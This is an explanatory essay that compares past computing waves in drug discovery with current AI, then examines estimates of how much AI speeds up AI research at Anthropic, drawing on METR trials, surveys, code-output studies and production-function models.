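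At a hospital in Bengaluru, Watson's recommendations agreed with the cancer specialists' in 93 percent of 638 breast cancer cases. When Watson and the doctors agree, the patient gets the same treatment with or without Watson. Watson could have added more in hospitals that lacked specialists, but IBM never showed in a trial that patients did better with it. In 2018, the news site STAT reported that, according to internal IBM documents, some of Watson's recommendations were unsafe and incorrect. IBM sold much of its health data business in 2022, and little of Watson for Oncology remains in use.

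### The case for expecting a repeat

Together, the earlier waves gave companies faster tools for nearly every step before human trials, yet Eroom's law held until about 2010. This is stronger evidence than any single disappointment because it suggests that speeding up most of the early steps was not enough.

Like Koller, the investor who writes LifeSciVC puts much of the blame on poorly chosen targets. He gives the example of p38, a protein involved in inflammation. Chemists published dozens of papers about finding better molecules to block it, but none of those molecules became an approved drug. He co-founded Nimbus, the company that later discovered zasocitinib, and he regards computer-aided design as a hugely important contributor to drug research, but only one of many.

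In *The golden age of computational materials science?* (Scientific American, 2013), the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar wrote that modelling played at least a modest role in nearly every drug design project. But he said the field still faced the same basic questions as in the 1980s, even with computers that were orders of magnitude faster.

One way to turn such a record into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. If *s* of *n* past cases succeeded, the rule estimates the chance that the next one will as

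(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The table applies it to the five waves (counting combinatorial chemistry and screening as one), and then to those five plus protein crystallography and DNA sequencing, using two definitions of success.

| Reference class | Became a routine research tool | Visibly raised drugs per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Five waves | 3 of 5, so 57% | 0 of 5, so 14% |
| With crystallography and sequencing | 5 of 7, so 67% | 0 of 7, so 11% |

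AI has arguably met the first definition of success already, so the second column matters more. Adding the two great successes makes the result in that column slightly worse, because neither technology visibly raised the industry's output per dollar. The result therefore depends more on the definition of success than on which technologies are on the list.

These percentages are rough. DENDRAL and Watson were not attempts to produce more drugs, and leaving them out raises the figure in the first row from 14 to 20 percent. More importantly, the rule treats each wave as separate evidence. If all five ran into the same bottleneck, they are closer to one observation than to five. The forecast then depends mainly on whether AI can relieve that bottleneck, and counting past failures does little to help us judge that.

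### Flat output can hide a contribution

The pessimistic argument also uses the wrong baseline. It compares drug output after each wave with output before it, rather than with what companies would have achieved without the new tools. If finding new drugs was getting harder, useful tools might only have slowed the decline.

The years since 2010 illustrate this. Output per dollar had been halving every nine years, and at that rate it would have fallen by a factor of about 3.2 over the next 15 years. Instead it stayed roughly flat, which left the industry about three times as productive as the old trend implied. This is partly because companies turned to rare diseases, but genomics helped make that possible, since many rare diseases have a single genetic cause that sequencing can find.

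This means that flat or falling output is poor evidence that the tools added little. It doesn't show that genomics caused the change, though. The old trend might have ended anyway, and nobody has separated the effects of new tools from those of regulation, prices and the choice of diseases.

### A list chosen for its disappointments

People remember Watson and the Fortune cover because the results fell so far short of the hopes. Technologies that quietly succeeded, such as computer weather forecasting, rarely appear on such lists. Meteorologists made the first computer forecasts in 1950, and over recent decades the useful range of forecasts has grown by about one day every ten years. Better computers, satellites and mathematics all contributed, but modern forecasting would be impossible without computing.

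Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so they can correct their models thousands of times in a career, while drug researchers may wait ten years to learn whether a target was worth pursuing. This suggests comparing AI in a given field with earlier computing in fields that could test their results about as quickly. The history of drug discovery is therefore a reasonable guide to AI in medicine but not to AI in mathematics, where the results of autumn 2026 already don't fit that pattern.

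Even within chemistry, the list of unsolved problems has become shorter. In 2013, Jogalekar's list included how to predict the folded structure of a protein, which AlphaFold2 largely answered seven years later. Other problems on the list, such as how to calculate the absolute strength with which a drug binds to its target, have proved harder. Lowe, a chemist who entered the industry in 1989, near the peak of an earlier boom, wrote in *Tantalising technology* (2015) that computational design "always looks like it's just about to work". He warned against trusting that impression, but thought it equally wrong to conclude that computational design would never work. He suspected that the booms and busts were small fluctuations in a rising trend.

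### Gains that arrive late

The economist Paul David made the best-known argument for patience in 1990, when people were asking why computers had not made the economy more productive. He compared computers with electric motors, as Scannell now does with AI. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they did not supply half until around 1920. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, once owners had rebuilt their factories, so anyone who judged electric motors by their effect in 1900 would have badly underestimated them.

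Drug research has long delays too. Chrencik and colleagues write that the first drugs influenced by structure-based design reached the market roughly 15 years after companies widely installed their own X-ray equipment. If the same delay applies to AlphaFold2, few drugs that depend on it would appear before about 2035. The lack of approved AI-discovered drugs in 2026 is therefore to be expected whether AI turns out to be revolutionary or only modestly useful.

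But the argument from delay has limits. Computer-aided drug design has had 45 years since the Fortune cover, longer than electric motors needed to transform factories. Anyone who cites David to defend a technology should say how long they expect the delay to last. Otherwise, the same defence would work just as well for technologies that never deliver the expected benefits.

If AI in drug research follows the same path as electric motors, the main gains would arrive around 2060, so the comparison gives little support to predictions of a rapid transformation. AI could spread faster than motors did, because a company can adopt software without rebuilding its laboratories, but this advantage doesn't extend to the parts of the process that depend on trials and regulators.

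### Does AI's breadth make it different?

Each earlier wave supplied tools for one or two steps of research, whereas current AI can search the literature, write code, design molecules, analyse images and draft documents for regulators. Amdahl's law shows why helping with more steps could matter. Suppose a project has five equally long steps. Making one step ten times faster makes the whole project only 1.2 times faster. Doing the same for four steps makes it 3.6 times faster, which is much more than four separate gains of 1.2 times would suggest.

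Earlier waves of computing, taken together, were also broad, but the step they didn't speed up still limited output. Breadth helps a great deal only if it extends to that limiting step. For drugs, that step is finding out which targets matter in patients. AI has helped choose targets, as with rentosertib, but nobody yet knows whether it chooses them better than people do.

A stronger version of the argument is that general-purpose AI can move to whichever step has become the slowest, as long as that step mostly requires thinking and information. A DNA sequencer can't design a clinical trial, so when sequencing became cheap, the industry needed a different tool for the next problem. AI's flexibility is a real difference from earlier waves, though it doesn't help with steps that have to wait for cells or patients.

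### Should sequencing and crystallography count?

If the reference class is "technologies that people expected to transform the discovery of medicines", these two clearly belong in it, because people made large promises about both. Some people might leave them out because they are laboratory methods, but both also depend heavily on computers. Excluding them while including Watson would be hard to justify.

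Neither wave noticeably raised drug output per dollar, but sequencing shows that a wave can look like a failure for ten years and then produce useful results. In 2003, researchers linked rare mutations in a gene called PCSK9 to very high cholesterol. Others soon found that people born with a broken copy of the gene had low cholesterol and less heart disease. This was unusually good evidence that a drug against PCSK9 would work, and the FDA approved two in 2015. An analysis published in 2024 estimated that drugs whose targets have this kind of genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval. In 2020, companies began designing COVID vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genome and had the first authorised before the end of the year.

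Sequencing had its clearest benefits where it improved the choice of drug target, which is also where Scannell and Koller think drug research most needs help. This supports their diagnosis more than it supports general pessimism about computing.

Crystallography shows that a technology's largest contribution can come through a later one. According to Chrencik and colleagues, robots raised the number of crystallisation experiments from dozens to thousands a day. DeepMind could not have trained AlphaFold without the structures that crystallographers produced. An economist assessing crystallography in 2010 would have counted a few dozen drugs and missed what may prove to be its most valuable product. AI may likewise contribute most through something that nobody is measuring yet, but that possibility is too vague to support a forecast.

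With these two included, the record suggests that a useful research technology usually becomes routine, takes 10 to 20 years to affect medicines, and helps most when it improves decisions about what to test.

### An early sign of a break

Most of the good news about AI in drug research so far is also what we would expect if this wave repeated the earlier ones. Companies are finding more candidates in less time, and the molecules seem to be somewhat better. Computer-aided design and mass screening brought similar gains.

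A break would show up first in Phase II, and most clearly among drugs that act on new, AI-chosen targets. The success of these drugs couldn't be explained by a competitor having already shown that the target works. Suppose that 20 percent of ordinary drugs with new targets succeed in Phase II. If AI doubled that to 40 percent, about 36 completed trials would give a good chance of detecting the difference, by the same formula as for AI-discovered drugs in general. Those results would arrive years before any change in the number of approvals.

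Drug companies' behaviour could provide a hint even sooner. If AI can predict which drugs will help patients, companies should start to cancel projects with good laboratory results because AI predicts they will fail, and stop paying for some of the animal and cell tests they now rely on. None of the earlier waves gave them enough confidence to do that on a large scale.

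## How much faster does AI make AI researchers?

AI's effect on AI research should be easier to measure than its effect on drug development, because AI researchers can often test an idea in days rather than years. Yet two estimates for Anthropic in April 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. The company's technical staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model not made generally available, made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the true figure was about 1.55 times. They may have been estimating different quantities, because "productivity uplift" has several meanings.

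### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes four of them.

- **Serial labor acceleration**, or *researcher uplift*, is the factor by which everyone at a company would have to speed up, in all their work, to achieve without AI what they now achieve with it.
- **Parallel labor acceleration** is the factor by which the company would have to grow instead, by adding people with similar skills who don't use AI.
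- **Acceleration of current work** is how many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
- **Share of work done by AI** can be, for example, the fraction of code that AI writes.

The same AI tools can score very differently depending on whether their benefit is measured as extra staff or as faster staff. Doubling a company's staff usually helps less than doubling everyone's speed, because some steps have to wait for others and larger teams spend more time coordinating. If AI helps as much as making everyone twice as fast, the company might need three or four times as many people to match it.

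The share of work done by AI is even harder to interpret. When AI writes 90 percent of a company's code, programmers still have to decide what to build, explain it to the AI and check the result, so it doesn't necessarily make them ten times as fast. They also do work other than coding. If coding used to take half their time and now took none, Amdahl's law implies they would finish their old workload only twice as fast.

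Acceleration of current work tends to be high because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). In the example, a document takes one hour with or without AI, but AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one. If the engineer splits a 40-hour week evenly between the two, weekly output rises from 20 documents and 4 pull requests to 20 of each.

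The work that filled a 40-hour week before AI would take 24 hours with it, which is 1.67 times as fast. The work that fills a 40-hour week now would take 120 hours without AI, so AI makes current work three times as fast. The gain in value lies between these figures. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises by a factor of 2.24. Someone who told a survey that AI had made them three times as fast would be right about their current tasks but would overstate their researcher uplift.

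METR shows that the three measures always come in this order if people divide their time to get the most value and correctly judge how much AI helps with each task. The gap between the measures can be very large when AI lets people finish a long task in almost no time. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard that would once have taken a month, even though they would never have spent even a day on it without AI. METR calls such projects "Cadillac tasks".

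The research group Epoch AI used the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to estimate how much AI speeds up current work. Epoch asked AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing fraction of days, a contributor's changes would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work. The estimates don't show how many of those changes the engineers would have thought worth making by hand.

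### A randomized trial that became hard to repeat

The most rigorous measurement is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 programmers from February to June 2025. The programmers worked on large, mature open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

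Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of nearly 40 percent.

Because the programmers chose the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. But they knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same people. The more lasting finding is that the programmers overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. They thought AI had cut their time by 20 percent, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their normal speed.

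METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time tasks took by 18 percent for the returning programmers and by 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. For the returning programmers, the interval ran from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

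METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because programmers kept some of their best uses of AI out of the trial. Some refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Even a few missing tasks like that could hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the programmer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no effect.

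METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Other programmers ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long any one task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models do speed up programmers materially but that this kind of trial had become unreliable. Randomizing people instead of tasks would stop them from picking tasks, but it would be even harder to recruit programmers who might have to give up AI entirely, and recruitment gets harder as AI becomes more useful.

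### What people report about themselves

Surveys avoid this problem by asking people to imagine working without AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the fourfold figure from April. It is the geometric mean of widely varying answers from technical staff, who compared working with the model to working without AI. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing else about the survey, not even the question it asked. He wrote that if he came to believe the true researcher uplift was 4, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four.

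In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and judging which ideas were worth pursuing. The model could still make staff much faster without being able to replace them.

METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company used in a February 2026 report on the risks of Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about those risks, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic, based on other evidence, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The fourfold figure came from a larger Slack poll of 130 people, though they were still estimating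 their own productivity.

METR (2026) then ran its own survey of 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders. It asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported being three times as fast with AI, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question. We would expect this gap if people use AI partly for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

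Other answers suggest that people find these questions hard. METR expected respondents to say that replacing their AI would take more extra colleagues than extra time, since colleagues have to coordinate, but it found no clear difference. It also looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public results of two of these people's work, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

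Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, close to the speedup that programmers in METR's trial expected just before AI slowed them down. If people still overestimate their speed by a factor of 1.5, the actual gain would be twofold, not threefold. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and people may judge better now that they have more experience with AI. METR's own staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

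The sample is also far from random. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR suggests that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about the definitions, even if they aren't typical.

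### More code, but few extra releases

Company records are less vulnerable to wishful thinking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged into the company's main code. By April 2026, active developers were each writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

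Some of that rise might have happened without AI. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more.

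The size of this effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compared users only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, because it paid for AI tools without limits.

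Developers didn't hit the target just by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. They also worked only about one extra day a month. But the average reviewer handled twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, though this measure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

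AI helped most with newer code. When developers used AI, output rose by 44 percent in the company's codebases created since 2022 and by 12 percent in older ones, though the true effect in the older ones could have been zero. This may help explain why METR's programmers, who worked on old and very large projects, gained so little in 2025.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work much closer to the point where people use it. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Many people who appear not to use AI use it privately, so the researchers compared each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

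Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone led developers to produce an estimated 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But developers worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the versions that users can install. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but people's total use of them did not.

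Demirer and colleagues explain this with bottlenecks, because someone still has to review the code, fit it together and decide when to publish. But counting releases may exaggerate the effect of these bottlenecks. A team that publishes once a month and puts twice as much into each version has doubled its output without making more releases. App use is also limited by how much time people have, but that limit matters little to an AI company that writes code to run its own experiments.

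The two studies suggest different reasons why AI's effect grows over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, but couldn't rule out that better models caused the rise. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who had adopted Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release. Its effect on them declined, levelled off for months, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. That suggests better models mattered more than practice. If so, a company that gets a new model first could see an immediate jump.

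### What eight times as much code implies

AI companies publish little data of this kind about themselves, but Anthropic has reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used this figure to estimate researcher uplift at the company.

Kwa started with a *production function*, a formula that gives research output from its inputs. In the simplest version, output is

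(code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, researcher uplift is *M*^β. Kwa assumed that coding took half of researchers' time, which gives 8^0.5, or 2.83.

This version assumes a particular answer to how well code can substitute for other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. At zero, output needs code and other work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At higher values, more of one can increasingly make up for less of the other. The simplest version sets σ to 1. More generally, if *g* is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding, researcher uplift *U* is

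*U* = [β *g*^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

and the increase in code is *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ − 1). Setting *M* to 8 and choosing a value for σ then determines both *g* and *U*.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
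| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects roughly cancel. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster. That would free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code.

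The cancellation is also partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate is proportional to (ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*, which is zero when *M* is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made researchers 1.3 times as productive at the rest of their work, his estimate would rise to about 3.2.

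Most of the other objections lower the estimate. AI may use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the uncertainty was large. If the same is true at Anthropic, real code output rose only about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code can explain most of the growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters.

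The extra code may also be less valuable. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa modelled a milder version of this problem, in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, and got an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. But his models assume that researchers divide their time sensibly, and some may write extra code because it is fun to do with AI.

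Nate Rush, who co-wrote the report on METR's trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one number. He suggests that AI's code may be 1.5 times as long as necessary and that perhaps half of what remains has very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The GitHub data supports Rush's caution about counting lines. Kwa's simple formula gives an uplift of 4.2 when applied to the 17.3-fold rise in lines, but 1.7 when applied to the rise in commits. Releases actually rose by a factor of 1.3. Anthropic's figure also counts lines, but it should be less inflated because it includes only merged code.

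Demirer and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. Kwa considers values below 0.5 implausible for Anthropic. By his formulas, an elasticity of 0.25 would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast, and researchers would spend less than 2 percent of their time coding. The two elasticities describe different steps, so both could be right. But if AI research has bottlenecks as tight as those on GitHub, much of Anthropic's extra code must be worth less than the code its staff used to write.

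### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even a precise figure for researcher uplift would not show how much faster AI improves, because researchers also need *experiment compute*, the computing power they use to test ideas. If they work four times as fast with the same number of chips, they will have more ideas than they can test.

Greenblatt's best guess is that progress in algorithms, meaning better ways to build and train models, is proportional to

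(labor)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If researcher uplift is 4 and compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers don't by themselves make training runs larger, so AI progress as a whole would be roughly 1.75 times as fast.

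Greenblatt considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, with compute making up the rest. The table uses his two-thirds weighting to show how much faster overall AI progress would be.

| Researcher uplift | Labor exponent 0.3 | Labor exponent 0.55 | Labor exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.24 | 1.51 | 1.71 |
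| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |

The choice of exponent matters about as much as the disagreement over uplift. With a labor exponent of 0.3, even the fourfold uplift would speed up AI progress by only about a third. With 0.7, it would more than double the pace.

The estimate also depends on the form of the equation. Greenblatt's version lets extra labor make up for scarce compute without limit. If labor and compute were as hard to substitute for each other as tasks are in Jones's model of research, a fourfold uplift would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, and no uplift could make them improve more than about 2.2 times as fast. Greenblatt thinks his version is closer to the truth, at least for increases below about thirtyfold.

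Anthropic's conclusions imply a much smaller role for labor than Greenblatt's formula does. Anthropic treats AI doubling the pace of AI progress as a warning threshold. In April, it estimated that reaching this threshold by making staff faster would require an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had measured. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x, and would give 40x only if the labor exponent were about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible. Anthropic had not published its calculation when Kwa wrote in July.

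People also mean different things by a doubling. Kwa uses the same exponents as Greenblatt but puts the necessary uplift at only 3.5, because he counts only the pace of research, not the contribution of larger training runs. Forecasters comparing such thresholds need to check which kind of progress each one refers to.

Growth in compute can also speed up research. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI gave researchers no help. Companies could buy the chips anyway, so this gain is not part of AI's counterfactual contribution. Anyone who tries to measure that contribution from how fast models improve, as Anthropic did in its April system card, therefore has to separate the effect of AI from that of more compute.

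## What caused the faster progress at Anthropic in 2026?

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the trend of Anthropic's earlier models. According to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, Anthropic's models seemed to be improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when the faster trend began. To find the cause, the company interviewed the people behind the main advances, and it credited human research rather than AI.

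In November, METR judged that AI was by then causing most of the acceleration. Both conclusions could be right, because they cover different periods. But METR's estimate of AI's share depends on who gets credit for the computing power researchers used, which is hard to decide.

### The jump at Mythos Preview

Anthropic measured the jump on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on AECI in two months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a higher estimate.

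Todd considered several explanations. One model far above a trend could be a fluke. Anthropic had also been behind its competitors, so it may have just caught up, and outside estimates on Epoch's original scale put Mythos Preview about on the industry's trend. Or Anthropic may have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't keep making jumps of that size, so this would have brought future progress forward without changing the long-run pace. Todd also thought AI might be learning general planning skills that help with tasks of any length.

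His last candidate was help from AI, but he doubted that the productivity gains were large enough. Anthropic's staff couldn't use Mythos Preview until they had built it, so the help had to come from earlier models. In February, the median staff estimate was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. By Greenblatt's formula, which combines labor with experiment compute, that would make overall AI progress about 1.3 times as fast. Making six months of progress in two, a threefold acceleration, would require researchers to be about 12 times as productive. Even the lowest acceleration in the system card, 1.86 times, would require them to be about 4.5 times as productive.

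Todd found chance, catching up and extra training compute more plausible than AI assistance. Greenblatt also doubted that AI was giving staff a large boost. But in his Redwood Research essay, he disputed Anthropic's claim that AI would have to help staff about ten times as much before progress doubled. He estimated that if staff were right that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, AI was already close to doubling the pace. Anthropic's argument therefore gave little assurance about the months after April, when its researchers could use Mythos Preview.

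### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers those months. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, was at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

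METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence was AECI, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

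When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so that their scores overstate what the models can do.

A single jump at Mythos Preview could also produce a steeper line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that people who looked only at public models could reasonably believe in one jump with no change of pace before or after. The unreleased models continue the faster rise, which makes that view hard to defend, but a jump could still explain part of the steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the data fitted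 well if the slope afterwards was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. He suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently. He warns, though, that the data are noisy enough to fit several explanations.

Even if Anthropic's rate of progress really did double, AI may not have been the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the scores of the industry's best models also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers were introducing reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI, and the AI agents of 2024 were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's doubling in late 2025 may have come from the same improvement in training methods, made about a year later.

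This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well, and METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. After a one-time change of method, scores should follow a steeper straight line, whereas help from AI should keep making the line steeper as the models improve. One year of scores with wide error bars is not yet enough to distinguish the two explanations.

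### How METR arrived at 80 percent

METR guesses that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's summary, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The guess rests partly on METR's confidence that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing training compute faster than before. This rules out Todd's compute explanation for the year as a whole, though Mythos Preview itself could still have used an unusual amount of compute.

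The researchers interviewed did not all give the same explanation. By dprkay's count, METR quotes 11 researchers, and two mentioned hiring. One called it the biggest factor and the other one of the two biggest. Another researcher favoured an explanation that METR could describe only as a "redacted non-AI factor".

Readers can't check how METR weighed these views. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could tell readers about the removals. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that these details could help its competitors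 move faster.

The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. So the 80 percent is an informed judgment by people who saw far more evidence than the public has, rather than a repeatable calculation.

One reason to take it seriously is that it contradicted what several informed people expected. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted progress in 2026 would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People who expected a small effect are less likely to have read a large one into ambiguous evidence.

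If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would be 1.18. If this had been true for the whole year to October 2026, Anthropic would have needed about seven more months to reach the same level without AI. That is probably an overestimate, because METR thinks other causes contributed more at the beginning.

### Whose contribution is the extra compute?

METR's statement about training compute doesn't cover experiment compute, the chips that researchers use to test ideas. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute accounts for so much of the faster progress that AI's share falls below half.

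He starts from Greenblatt's formula, in which algorithmic progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as fast, so that they have *K* times as many ideas to test. If extra compute costs no more per chip than before, the company should then use *K* times as much of it. Progress goes up by

*K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, so AI gets 55 percent of the gain and compute gets 45 percent. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's essay, he treats METR's 80 percent as the joint effect of AI and the compute that came with it. The same split then gives AI 44 percent of the acceleration and compute 36 percent, with the remaining 20 percent going to other causes.

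People can agree on the formula and still disagree about AI's share of the progress. For example, suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast and the company responds by quadrupling the compute for experiments.

| Labor | Experiment compute | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Usual amount | 1.00 |
| With AI | Usual amount | 2.14 |
| Without AI | Four times as much | 1.87 |
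| With AI | Four times as much | 4.00 |

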